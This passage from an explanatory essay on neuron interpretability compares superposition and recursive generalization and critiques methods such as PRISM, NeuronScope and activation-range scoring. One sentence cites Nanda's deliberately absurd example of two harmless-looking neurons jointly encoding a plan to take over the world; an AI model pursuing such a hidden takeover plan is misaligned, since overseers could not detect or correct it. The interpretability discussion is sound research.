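Cammarata's best example from language models is a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr". It also fired on some Bengali and on many web addresses containing Base64, a scheme that writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both.

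Base64 turns every three characters of ordinary English text into four new ones, so "pro" becomes "cHJv" and "pre" becomes "cHJl". The encoding of any lower-case word that starts with "pr" begins with "cHJ" if the word starts at the beginning of a group of three. The offshoot may therefore have required the neuron to learn only one more short string that goes with "pr". The encoding looks quite different if "pr" falls elsewhere in the group, as when "apr" becomes "YXBy". A neuron that fires on both "cHJ" and "YXBy" has learned something more general than "cHJ".

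In Bengali, too, the neuron might respond to the sound "pr" or to words whose English translations start with "pr". Testing it on *prothom*, which has the sound but means "first", and *dam*, which means "price" but lacks the sound, can distinguish these explanations.

"pr" could also turn up by chance. If one word in 50 starts with "pr", a 40-word passage has a 55 percent chance of containing at least one. Finding "pr" somewhere in a long decoded address is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the neuron fires at the exact position of the "pr" word and does not fire on addresses that encode other words.

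### Stories that fit anything

People easily find a common theme after seeing the examples, and this is the most serious problem for Cammarata's account. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

An example in Hyperdimensional, which is sympathetic to the essay, shows how easily this can happen. It describes an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. These seem unrelated, but Italy makes all of them. However, Italy also makes many other things, and "goods that countries export" would fit the list just as well.

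A rough calculation shows how easily such a fit can arise by chance. Suppose a researcher can think of 1,000 themes, and each has a 20 percent chance of covering any given input. For four unrelated inputs, the expected number of themes that cover all four is 1,000 × 0.2⁴, or 1.6, so the researcher will probably find one. For eight inputs, the expected number falls to about 0.003, so a theme that fits all eight is unlikely to be a coincidence.

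Vague themes are more likely to fit by luck. If each of the 1,000 themes covers half of all inputs, about four of them will fit all eight by luck. It is therefore important to include inputs that the theme should exclude. Adding four inputs on which the neuron does not fire reduces the expected number of themes that fit by luck to about 0.25.

The best defence is to try new inputs, as with the recipes and love scenes above. A theme that covers half of all inputs has a one in 256 chance of sorting eight new ones correctly by luck. The V-shape reading has passed an informal version of this test, with a pool table on one side and a snail's shell on the other. A stronger version would use many images that someone other than Cammarata had sorted into "V" and "not V" without seeing the neuron's activations.

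### Relatives that no longer look alike

Cammarata's account of how the "iy" neuron developed, if correct, explains why the two patterns share a neuron. But someone who wants to predict when it fires would still need to know both patterns, because they couldn't infer "do it yourself" from the letters "iy".

Words have the same problem. English speakers named the lifting machine a "crane" because it resembles the long-necked bird. The two senses are related, but a dictionary still has to list both.

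Cammarata argues that we should treat such a neuron as one neuron with a few meanings, grouped because the network processes them similarly. This is reasonable as an explanation of why the meanings share a neuron, but not as a way to count them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, IBTimes UK reports.

Relatedness by descent also makes it hard to refute the claim that inputs share a neuron because they are related. "Iy" is close to "diy", which is close to "do it yourself", which leads to home repairs, plumbing, lead pipes and the Roman Empire. With enough steps, one can connect any two inputs. Sometimes two inputs can be connected in more than one way. In the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, a Colorado neuron occasionally fires for "Tornado". The two words have similar spellings, but eastern Colorado also has many tornadoes.

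A researcher can test this account by saving copies of the model at many stages of training and examining the neuron in each one. The neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", and at the stage in between, "do it yourself" should already produce a slightly higher sum than unrelated phrases do. If the neuron learned the long phrase first, or learned both at the same time, the account would be wrong.

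### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts allow a neuron to fire on several topics, and both predict narrower neurons in larger models. Under superposition, a larger model has less need to share. Under recursive generalization, it has room for the offshoots to get neurons of their own. Neurons with one clear meaning are also compatible with both, because toy networks gave important features their own neurons. The accounts disagree about the following:

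| What researchers could examine | Superposition predicts | Recursive generalization predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers of a shared neuron | Often unrelated, and rarely present together | Related, and possibly often present together |
| Growth during training | New triggers need no link to old ones | New triggers appear next to old ones |
| Networks with too little room | Unrelated features share neurons | Neurons cover broader concepts |
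| Weak firings | Include interference from unrelated features | Mostly on related material |
| Features spread over several neurons | The neurons may have nothing to do with the feature | The neurons represent related ideas |

The available evidence on weak firings is Cammarata's own experience. For instance, he has found a neuron for Donald Trump that fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with Trump.

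More systematic evidence comes from features that are spread over several neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This fits the idea that a model builds narrow concepts out of broader ones, as in the flamenco example, better than the idea that it stores them in unrelated neurons, as when "car" is stored in dog neurons. However, somebody had to judge which concepts were related, and a model could store facts differently from other features.

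Neurons that are easy to interpret individually can still combine in ways their descriptions don't reveal. Hindustan Times reports a deliberately absurd example from Nanda, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. An accurate description of either neuron alone would not mention the plan. To rule out such cases, researchers have to check what later layers do with combinations of neurons, as Cammarata did for the car and the dogs.

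Retraining a network from different random weights is another way to compare the accounts. If cats and cars share a neuron because of their shape, the retrained networks should keep developing V-shape detectors. Under superposition, the pairs could change with each retraining. Both accounts could predict a recurring pair of similar features that never occur together. The useful cases are similar features that often occur together, where the accounts' predictions differ, and dissimilar features that seldom occur together.

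The Pythia neuron that fires on "factors" after "prime" and on "Coven" after "International" is a good test case. It looks like an arbitrary mixture, and it comes from a very small language model, where superposition should be strongest. EleutherAI has published copies of the Pythia models from 154 stages of training, so researchers can look for the steps by which this neuron acquired its triggers. Finding a chain of intermediate phrases would be surprising evidence for recursive generalization. If the neuron came to fire on "International Coven" without such a chain, Cammarata's account wouldn't explain the sharing, though the cause could still be an accident of the initial weights rather than superposition.

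## Testing a description of when a neuron fires

A description of a neuron is a prediction of when the neuron will fire, so researchers can check it against recorded activations. They can score the match in several ways, and which description scores best can depend on the method.

### One neuron, several scores

The invented "hereby" neuron is a convenient test case because we know exactly what makes it fire. Suppose we run 10,000 tokens of mixed text through the model and record these activations:

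| Kind of token | Number of tokens | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token in legal text | 480 | 1.0 |
| "hereby" in legal text | 20 | 4.5 |
| "hereby" in other text | 30 | 1.5 |
| Everything else | 9,470 | 0 |

The two obvious descriptions are "legal text" and "the word 'hereby'". Of the 530 tokens on which the neuron fires, "legal text" covers 500 (94 percent) and "hereby" covers only 50 (9 percent). If we look only at the 50 strongest examples, "hereby" seems clearly better, because all 50 are that word and 30 come from text that has nothing to do with law.

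Counting treats an activation of 1.0 the same as one of 4.5. A correlation takes the strength into account. Let d be 1 on tokens that fit the description and 0 on all others, and let a be the activation. Then:

r = (average of d × a − average of d × average of a) ÷ (spread of d × spread of a)

For "legal text", d and a average 0.05 and 0.0615, their product averages 0.057, and their spreads (standard deviations) are 0.218 and 0.302. The correlation is therefore about 0.82. The same calculation for "hereby" gives 0.62.

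So the correlation is also higher for "legal text", but by a much smaller margin than the count, because "hereby" produces the largest activations. If "hereby" produced an activation of 10 in contracts instead of 4.5, the correlation would be higher for "hereby" (0.69) than for "legal text" (0.59), even though the neuron would still fire on the same tokens.

| Description | Fits the 50 strongest examples | Covers all firings | Correlation |
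|---|---|---|---|
| "legal text" | 40% | 94% | 0.82 |
| "hereby" | 100% | 9% | 0.62 |
| "legal text or 'hereby'" | 100% | 100% | 0.86 |

All of these numbers are correct. The neuron fires most strongly on "hereby", and it fires most often in legal text. A researcher who reports only one of the scores has already partly decided what the neuron is about. The either-or description scores best on every measure, but it would do so even if the second trigger were an unrelated word such as "avocado", so its scores don't show that the two triggers are related.

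### The tests of 2021 to 2023

The first systematic tests used models that are now several generations old, so their numbers are out of date, but their mistakes are still easy to repeat.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the pattern a neuron appears to follow depends on the text used to test it. BERT is a 2018 Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. For a given position in that list, the researchers printed the ten sentences that produced the highest values in each of four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from novels.

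Entry 221's top sentences from Quora were all questions about the meaning of a song. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with a date and described a historical event, and in the novels they were about someone pulling an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. The pattern was clear in each collection, but the three patterns were unrelated. Across the four collections, the entries studied had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

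They also tried random directions, which mix all 768 entries and shouldn't mean anything in particular. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were the highest-scoring ones or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for single entries and 82 percent of those for random directions, but in only 14 percent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

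Their main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours, and they resemble each other even if the direction has no meaning. Annotators also varied a lot, with one finding an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another finding 1.6.

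These "neurons" are entries in the model's running vector, not the MLP neurons discussed here. The running vector has no privileged basis, so it is not very surprising that random directions did just as well. MLP neurons might do better than random directions in the same test, but their results would also depend on the choice of text.

The description a researcher chooses for the "hereby" neuron depends on the text used to test it. In a collection of only contracts, "legal text" fits every token, so it can't explain any difference in activation, while "hereby" has a correlation of 1 with activation. A researcher testing on wedding speeches would also choose "hereby". They would choose "legal text" only if they used a mixed collection or contracts that avoid the word "hereby".

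Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some meaning that held across different collections of text. They measured how often each of 915 common words appeared as an entry's value rose. In 1.9 percent of entry-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance.

#### Explain, simulate and score

In 2023, OpenAI automated both the writing and the testing of descriptions. The idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons came from Cammarata, and his colleague William Saunders devised the scoring. The method has three steps:

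1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads excerpts of text with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron fires on.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the description and some text, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. **Score.** The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

The second step turns a vague phrase into numbers, which let OpenAI score descriptions for all roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. About 1,700 scored at least 0.8. A low score may mean that the description is poor, or that GPT-4 is bad at predicting activations from a good one.

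The choice of excerpts matters even more. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes each score as coming from ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five random. Suppose we do this for the "hereby" neuron with excerpts of ten tokens. The five strongest would each contain one "hereby" at 4.5 and nine ordinary legal tokens at 1.0, and the five random ones might well contain no firing. On these 100 tokens, the correlation is 0.87 for "hereby" and 0.67 for "legal text". On the full 10,000 tokens, it was 0.62 and 0.82, so the sampling alone changed which description scored higher.

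#### Separate tests for two kinds of error

A description can predict firing that doesn't occur or miss firing that does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured these errors separately, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that make the neuron fire. Recall is the share of texts making the neuron fire that fit the description. Bricken and colleagues call these measures sensitivity and specificity, respectively.

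The description "legal text" has 100 percent precision and 94 percent recall for the "hereby" neuron. A broader description such as "formal writing" would have 100 percent recall if it covered all 530 of the neuron's firings. But if it fit 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens, its precision would be only 27 percent.

OpenAI's score rarely detects errors of precision. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000" and "2001". The description's predictions of firing are wrong half the time. But if 1 percent of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is only about 5 percent, so the score will usually miss the error.

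To look for such errors, the researchers took 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each passage fitted the description. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. Among these 300 neurons, OpenAI's score did not predict which descriptions would do well (the correlation was −0.1).

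One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, described as firing on colour words, did not fire on "magenta" but did fire somewhere in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

The test counted any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response to the bakery sentence counted as much as a strong one. If only strong firings matter, a recall of 0.50 makes the descriptions look worse than they are. The threshold can't explain the low precision, because even a faint response was enough to confirm a prediction.

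The researchers also used a simple classifier to predict a description from several neurons at once. With 16 neurons chosen for their similar descriptions, the combined measure of precision and recall rose to 0.73. But 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so at that size choosing neurons by their descriptions hardly helped.

#### A blinded comparison

Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder directions in their one-layer model. One of them scored neurons and directions from 0 to 14, based on examples from across their whole range of activations, without being told which were which. The median direction scored 12, but the median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

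The gap is too large to be noise, but it comes from a single rater, who was also one of the researchers, and from a very small model. The scale also gave higher scores to neurons with one consistent explanation, so a neuron with two clear meanings would have scored poorly.

### Methods that allow for several meanings

More recent methods give a neuron several descriptions. This suits polysemantic neurons better, but it requires a way to compare, say, five descriptions with one.

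#### PRISM

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* computes a neuron's average activation over each 512-token excerpt. It samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent by activation, so that the strongest don't dominate. A second model converts each excerpt to a list of numbers that reflects its content, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the excerpts into five groups. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group and describes what they share.

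To test a description, Gemini writes ten new texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these texts produces a higher average activation than a random text, so we would expect guessing to score 0.5. The main comparison covered 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, with OpenAI's descriptions as the baseline.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | Average score | Score of the best description per neuron |
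|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, one description | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| PRISM, one group | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PRISM, five groups | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| PRISM, ten groups | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Five PRISM descriptions borrowed from other neurons | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The main result, 0.85 against 0.64, compares the best of five attempts with a single attempt. Choosing the best of five can raise the score even when the descriptions are of the wrong neurons. In the last row, five descriptions of other neurons score 0.52 on average, close to guessing, but the best of the five scores 0.65, slightly more than OpenAI's description of the right neuron.

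In the second row, PRISM scores 0.75 with only one group, so about half of its improvement over OpenAI doesn't come from allowing several meanings. The margins of error for 0.75 and 0.64 overlap, so even this part of the improvement is uncertain. As the number of groups grows, the best description improves and the average one gets worse. If GPT-2 XL neurons typically had five separate meanings, we would expect all five descriptions to do well.

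PRISM would also miss that the "hereby" neuron fires on that word outside legal text. A contract of 512 tokens has an average activation of at least 1.0, while a wedding speech with a single "hereby" averages about 0.003, so all 1,000 excerpts would be legal. The algorithm would still have to split them into five groups, perhaps leases, wills, court rulings and so on. Whether the neuron looked polysemantic would then depend on how similar the five descriptions were.

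Seven people checked this last step for eight neurons and autoencoder directions. They wrote their own descriptions of the groups and rated how similar they were. Their ratings mostly agreed with PRISM's similarity scores. But they worked from the algorithm's groups, so their agreement supports the labels but is not evidence for the grouping.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the five descriptions of one neuron often differed about as much as five descriptions of different neurons. That could mean these neurons are extremely polysemantic. However, the average description scored only 0.52, so many were probably wrong, and wrong descriptions needn't resemble each other.

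The paper's main example is the GPT-2 XL neuron mentioned earlier, which has separate descriptions about quantities, opinions and indefinite articles. OpenAI had listed it as possibly monosemantic, but each description scores 0.98 or 0.99. The descriptions seem to be good ones of three different things, but phrases such as "a week" and "a great trip" would fit more than one of them, and the test doesn't rule out that the neuron responds to something the three have in common.

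#### NeuronScope

*NeuronScope*, from January 2026, splits the description instead of the texts. GPT-4o reads a neuron's strongest examples, writes down every plausible trigger, and breaks them into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #". A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the candidate with the best score. The score is again a correlation between predicted and real activations, but a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the purpose makes the predictions.

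The researchers applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. They found between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in the fifth layer of Llama.

The only numerical baseline is the same method without the rewriting, so these results show that rewriting helps, but not that several descriptions predict a neuron's firing better than one. Part of the gain may come from picking the best of up to 40 candidates, unless the final scores used different text from the selection.

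One of the Llama neurons is a real counterpart to the "hereby" neuron. An earlier method described it as firing on the names of particular American cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gives it three descriptions: the token "Rolla" in any text, towns known for an institution or event, and the names of populated places worldwide.

NeuronScope counts these as three meanings, but each is a special case of the next. Rolla is a town with a university, and such towns are populated places. It seems more natural to say that the neuron has one broad pattern and responds more strongly to some examples of it than to others. The count of three doesn't show this, and it also wouldn't show the effect of a token term, such as the neuron firing on "Rolla" as a surname.

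The grouping can also lose triggers. For another neuron in the same layer, GPT-4o's first account included words such as "calculate" and "compute", along with various code symbols. The final six descriptions are all about code, including two about the symbol #, and they leave out the calculation words.

#### Ranges of activation

If a neuron has several meanings, each might produce activations of a different size. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) built a method on this idea. They took labelled texts, such as news stories labelled as world affairs, sport, business or science. For each label, they computed the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activation and assigned the label the range within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. If the activations for a label follow a bell curve, this range contains about 99 percent of them.

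They tested the ranges by trying to make a model fail on one label and no others. The baseline sets the chosen neurons to zero on every text. Their method sets a neuron to zero only when its activation falls in the target label's range. These are the results for news stories in Llama 3.2 3B, with 30 percent of the neurons in one late layer selected:

| | Whole neurons set to zero | Only the label's range set to zero |
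|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy on the target label | 93 points | 94 points |
| Fall in accuracy on the other labels | 66 points | 48 points |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (7.0 before) | 12.8 | 8.0 |

The results in the first row were almost bound to be about equal, because the range contains nearly all of the activations on the target label. The second row, which shows accuracy on the other labels, is the one that matters. If different labels occupied separate ranges, removing one range would barely affect accuracy on the others. In Llama, that accuracy still fell by 48 points, so the ranges must overlap a good deal. GPT-2 did much better on encyclopedia articles, where the drop on the other labels shrank from 15 points to 1.5.

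As in the BERT study, the "neurons" are entries in the running vector, whose values tend to follow a bell curve. The rule can go badly wrong for MLP neurons, whose values are often close to zero and occasionally large. The "hereby" neuron has a mean of 1.14 in legal text and a standard deviation of 0.69, so the range for "legal text" would run from about −0.6 to 2.9. That range includes the neuron's value on "hereby" in a wedding speech but excludes its value on "hereby" in a contract.

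Haider and colleagues also count a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30 percent most active for more than one label. By this standard, over 60 percent of the selected neurons in GPT-2 were shared between positive and negative film reviews. But a neuron that responds to writing about films would be highly active for both.

#### A measure for image models

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to determine how separate the groups of inputs that activate a neuron must be before we call it polysemantic. For each neuron in an image model, they sorted the 50 image patches that activate it most into two to five groups. They then scored how well separated the groups are, how well they match the images' labels, and how clearly each group has a name of its own. Their index compares each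 score with what chance would produce and multiplies the three results, so a neuron must do well on all three to get a high index.

Comparing with chance is a good idea, and the language-model methods mostly don't do it. However, for the first score, Gupta and Kumar say they created the chance version by rotating all the patches' vectors together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the groups should be exactly as separate as before. It is hard to see how this comparison could distinguish real neurons from chance perfectly, as they report it did.

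The ranking of neurons was also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original. For the naming score, changing the model that compares images with words gave a correlation of 0.21.

### What a better score can hide

A longer description usually scores better. For the "hereby" neuron, adding "or 'hereby'" to "legal text" raises the correlation from 0.82 to 0.86, and adding that "hereby" produces much stronger activations raises it to about 0.91. A description with all three levels from the table would score 1.00, but we still couldn't say whether the neuron has one meaning or two, because a neuron that fired on legal text and "avocado" would get identical scores.

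A long enough description can also fit the peculiarities of a few excerpts. One of NeuronScope's descriptions covers the word "combo", but only when it refers to the strategic pairing of two particular pieces of video game equipment. Such a description may predict the neuron's firing on similar text but tell us little about the neuron. Researchers could apply a fixed penalty for each extra condition, but then the number of meanings they count would depend on the size of the penalty.

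A description's score also depends on the text used to test it. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports scores for the same neurons and descriptions on test texts written by other language models. When Gemini wrote the texts, the best PRISM descriptions scored 0.85 and OpenAI's scored 0.64. When Qwen3 32B wrote them, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. PRISM stayed ahead whichever model wrote the texts, but its lead shrank from 0.21 with Gemini to 0.04 with Qwen3 32B.

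Weak firings are common and are the hardest to test. In the "hereby" example, 480 of the 530 firings are less than a quarter as strong as the strongest. Most methods leave weak firings out, but PRISM repeated its procedure with excerpts from lower parts of the activation range. Descriptions based on the bottom quarter scored 0.69 at best, hardly more than the 0.65 for descriptions borrowed from other neurons.

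The test can't show that weak activations have no pattern, because a description scores well only if matching texts activate the neuron more than random texts do. Texts that match a correct description of the bottom quarter of activations should activate the neuron less than random texts do, so even a correct description would score poorly.

One remedy is to draw the same number of examples from each level of activation. If we take ten tokens each at 1.0, 1.5 and 4.5 from the "hereby" neuron, the descriptions "legal text" and "hereby" each fit 20 of the 30. The tie is again a result of the sampling, but scoring each level separately shows where a description fails. "Legal text" fits every token at 1.0 and 4.5 and none at 1.5. Complete failure at only one level suggests a second trigger, and the researcher can start with the examples at that level to look for it.

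## Judging a neuron by what it does in the model

An either-or description of the "hereby" neuron scores equally well whether its second trigger is "hereby" or "avocado". We can look at what happens inside the model when the neuron fires to tell these cases apart. Under this approach, two firings have the same meaning if the same computation produces them and they have the same effect, even if the texts look very different.

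Tigges and colleagues take roughly this approach, starting from a neuron's function in the network and treating the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. They argue that a neuron's responses can seem unrelated until one understands the computation they support.

Judging by function could change the conclusion about the Llama neuron for which *NeuronScope* produced three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and populated places. If the same earlier neurons cause all three kinds of firing and the same later neurons use them, the neuron has one function, and the three descriptions only sort the texts it fires on.

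### Tracing causes and effects

A neuron reads a sum, so researchers can split its input according to where each part came from. Take a plain neuron in a late layer and ignore the rescaling of the stream. At its position, the stream contains the token's vector t, everything attention has added (c), and the outputs of all the earlier neurons. If those neurons have activations a₁, a₂ and so on, and output vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, then:

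w · x = w · t + w · c + a₁ (w · v₁) + a₂ (w · v₂) + …

Training fixes both w and v₁, so w · v₁ works as the connection strength between two neurons, and only the activations change from text to text. If our neuron has activation a and output vector v, it likewise adds a (z · v) to the sum of a later neuron with input weights z.

A full trace is more complicated than this, because attention also brings in the outputs of earlier neurons from other positions, and gated neurons multiply two sums together. It still produces a list of what contributed to the neuron's firing and a list of what that firing changed.

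The "hereby" neuron's firing has two causes, the token term in a wedding speech and the context term on ordinary words in a contract. The effect might still be the same, since formal wording is likely to follow in both cases. If the second trigger is "avocado" instead, the causes differ in the same way, but formal wording is no more likely after "avocado" than after any other fruit. So only their effects distinguish the two neurons. Someone who also requires the same cause would say that both neurons have two meanings.

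### Sorting firings into modes

Tigges and colleagues use the term "subcircuit" for the part of the network around a firing, including the earlier neurons that drive the firing and the later ones that use it. They collect many subcircuits for each neuron and cluster them into modes, which are groups of firings with similar causes and effects.

A small invented example shows how such a grouping could work. Suppose a neuron responds to "Colorado" and sometimes to "Tornado", and we add up what it receives from earlier neurons of four kinds:

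| Firing | Place names | Spelling | Weather | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Colorado" in a travel guide | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Colorado" in an election report | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tornado" in a storm warning | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| "Colorado" in a baseball report | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The cosine similarity between the travel guide and the election report is almost 1, so any sensible method would put them in the same mode. The similarity between the travel guide and the storm warning is only 0.12, which makes "Tornado" a separate mode. The baseball report is harder to place, with a similarity of 0.65 to the travel guide. Merging above a threshold of 0.5 gives two modes here, while a threshold of 0.8 gives three.

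So the researcher must still decide what counts as "unrelated", now by deciding how similar two subcircuits must be to belong to the same mode. This is a smaller problem because the researcher can state the similarity threshold and try others, but the number of modes still depends on the threshold.

Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. The other neurons have a small number of important modes, which the researchers can interpret with their tools. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important firings serve a small set of functions, not that every neuron has one meaning.

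They also ran random-direction baselines, which any such result needs. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, random directions looked as meaningful to the annotators as single entries did. But random directions are an easy baseline for MLP neurons to beat. A direction that mixes hundreds of neurons combines the causes and effects of all of them, so we would expect it to have many modes even if the typical neuron had five. Beating this baseline would show that neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures, but it wouldn't show how many meanings each neuron has.

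### The Colorado neuron

The appendix of the Goodfire paper describes a real neuron for Colorado with a rare Tornado mode. The neuron has only one output vector, v, which it adds for both words, but the effect need not be the same.

The Colorado neuron's effect depends on which later neurons are close to firing. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one later neuron promotes "Springs", another promotes "warning", and both have a bias of −3. When the Colorado neuron fires, it adds 2 to the "Springs" neuron's input and 1 to the "warning" neuron's input. The context adds 1.5 to the "Springs" neuron's input if the text is about places, and 2.5 to the "warning" neuron's input if the text is about storms.

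| | "Springs" neuron | "warning" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| "Colorado" in a travel guide | 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 |
| "Tornado" in a storm report | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 1 + 2.5 − 3 = 0.5 |

After ReLU, the travel guide activates only the "Springs" neuron and the storm report only the "warning" neuron. Ablating the Colorado neuron would turn off whichever of the two was active. The same vector therefore has two different effects, depending on the rest of the stream. Tigges and colleagues include two case studies of how the model separates such different meanings.

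In this invented version, the neuron is polysemantic when judged by causes and effects, although one mode dominates. If it fires on "Colorado" 990 times for every ten times it fires on "Tornado", and each firing has an equal effect, the Tornado mode accounts for 1 percent of its causal effect. A summary of the neuron can leave out the Tornado mode, but someone studying how the model handles storm reports needs to include it, because it may be all the neuron does in those reports.

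The Tornado mode could also be interference that the similar spelling causes and later neurons cancel. It would then have its own cause but no function. The same ablations as for "hereby" in the wedding speech could settle this.

### Four tests of a description

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it in ordinary language. They then checked the descriptions with four tests: detection, simulation, input synthesis and mode classification.

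For detection, a judge model uses the description to predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is easy to rule out. A judge model given only the description that a neuron responds to Colorado will seldom confuse a passage about Denver with a random recipe. Passages about Utah or tornadoes would be a harder test.

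A missing mode would also hardly affect the score. Suppose half of the test passages make the neuron fire, and one in 50 of those contains "Tornado" instead of "Colorado". A judge who doesn't know about the Tornado mode gets those passages wrong, but they make up only 1 percent of the test, so the judge can still score 99 percent.

The simulation test improves on the explain-simulate-score method of 2023, which compared predicted activations with real ones. Here the judge again predicts the activation at each token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. The researchers then measure how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these predictions can undo:

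share recovered = (loss with the neuron ablated − loss with the simulated neuron) ÷ (largest reduction possible)

Suppose ablation raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and a simulation can undo at most 0.008 of that increase. A simulation that brings the loss down to 2.0042 then recovers 73 percent of what can be recovered. Tigges and colleagues report this score. It has a clear advantage over a correlation, because a wrong prediction doesn't lower it where the model doesn't use the neuron. But it gives little weight to a rare mode, even one the model depends on.

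In input synthesis, the judge writes text that should make the neuron fire. These texts produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons. But a description can pass this test by covering only one trigger. Someone who knew only that the neuron fires on "hereby" in contracts could write a contract full of the word and get very strong activations, without knowing that it also fires in wedding speeches.

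A description that covers only the main mode could therefore do well at detection, simulation and input synthesis. Mode classification, which involves telling a neuron's modes apart, is the most relevant of the four tests to polysemanticity, but it can only cover modes that the clustering has already found.

### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone, of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Dunlap, of Anthropic, focus on what each neuron contributes to a model's output. They check their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

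Researchers interpret a neuron's output vector, v, with the J-lens (short for Jacobian lens). The simpler method, multiplying v by the unembedding matrix, ignores the layers between the neuron and the model's output, which the J-lens is meant to account for. *The Test That Knows It Is a Test*, a commentary on the method, explains that the lens assigns each word the pattern in the model's activations that, on average, raises the chance of the word appearing later in the text. Researchers compute this average over a fixed set of texts.

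If jₖ is the pattern for token k at a given layer, a natural way to score an output vector is:

score of token k = jₖ · v

A high score means that a positive activation tends to promote the token, and a strongly negative score means that a negative activation does.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. When its gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it subtracts its output vector from the stream. A researcher who read the vector without accounting for the sign would see the reverse of what the neuron does. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John", which isn't surprising, because the name is what the model is about to output and needn't appear in the text so far.

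This neuron has one meaning if we judge it by its effect, but it may have two if we judge it by its causes, since quite different earlier neurons could detect a question about hacking tools and a question about the Bible. The two research groups could therefore disagree about how many meanings the neuron has even if they agree on all the facts.

The next step is to try other questions with the answer "John", such as the first name of Lennon or President Kennedy. If the neuron also fires on those, it has a general role, but if it fires only for the Gospel and the password cracker, it encodes two particular facts that happen to share an answer.

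Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports judging neurons by their output vectors, because otherwise the same vector might represent "John" in one layer and something else in the next.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer more support in the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used neurons' output vectors as steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. These worked about as well as steering vectors from trained methods, so the output vectors have a usable effect even when researchers add them regardless of the neurons' inputs.

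The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword search. This would make sense if what a neuron adds is more consistent than what makes it fire. But a Claude agent or a similarity search chose these neurons for this task, so we can infer little about a typical neuron from their success.

### Why "at once" is weaker than "ever"

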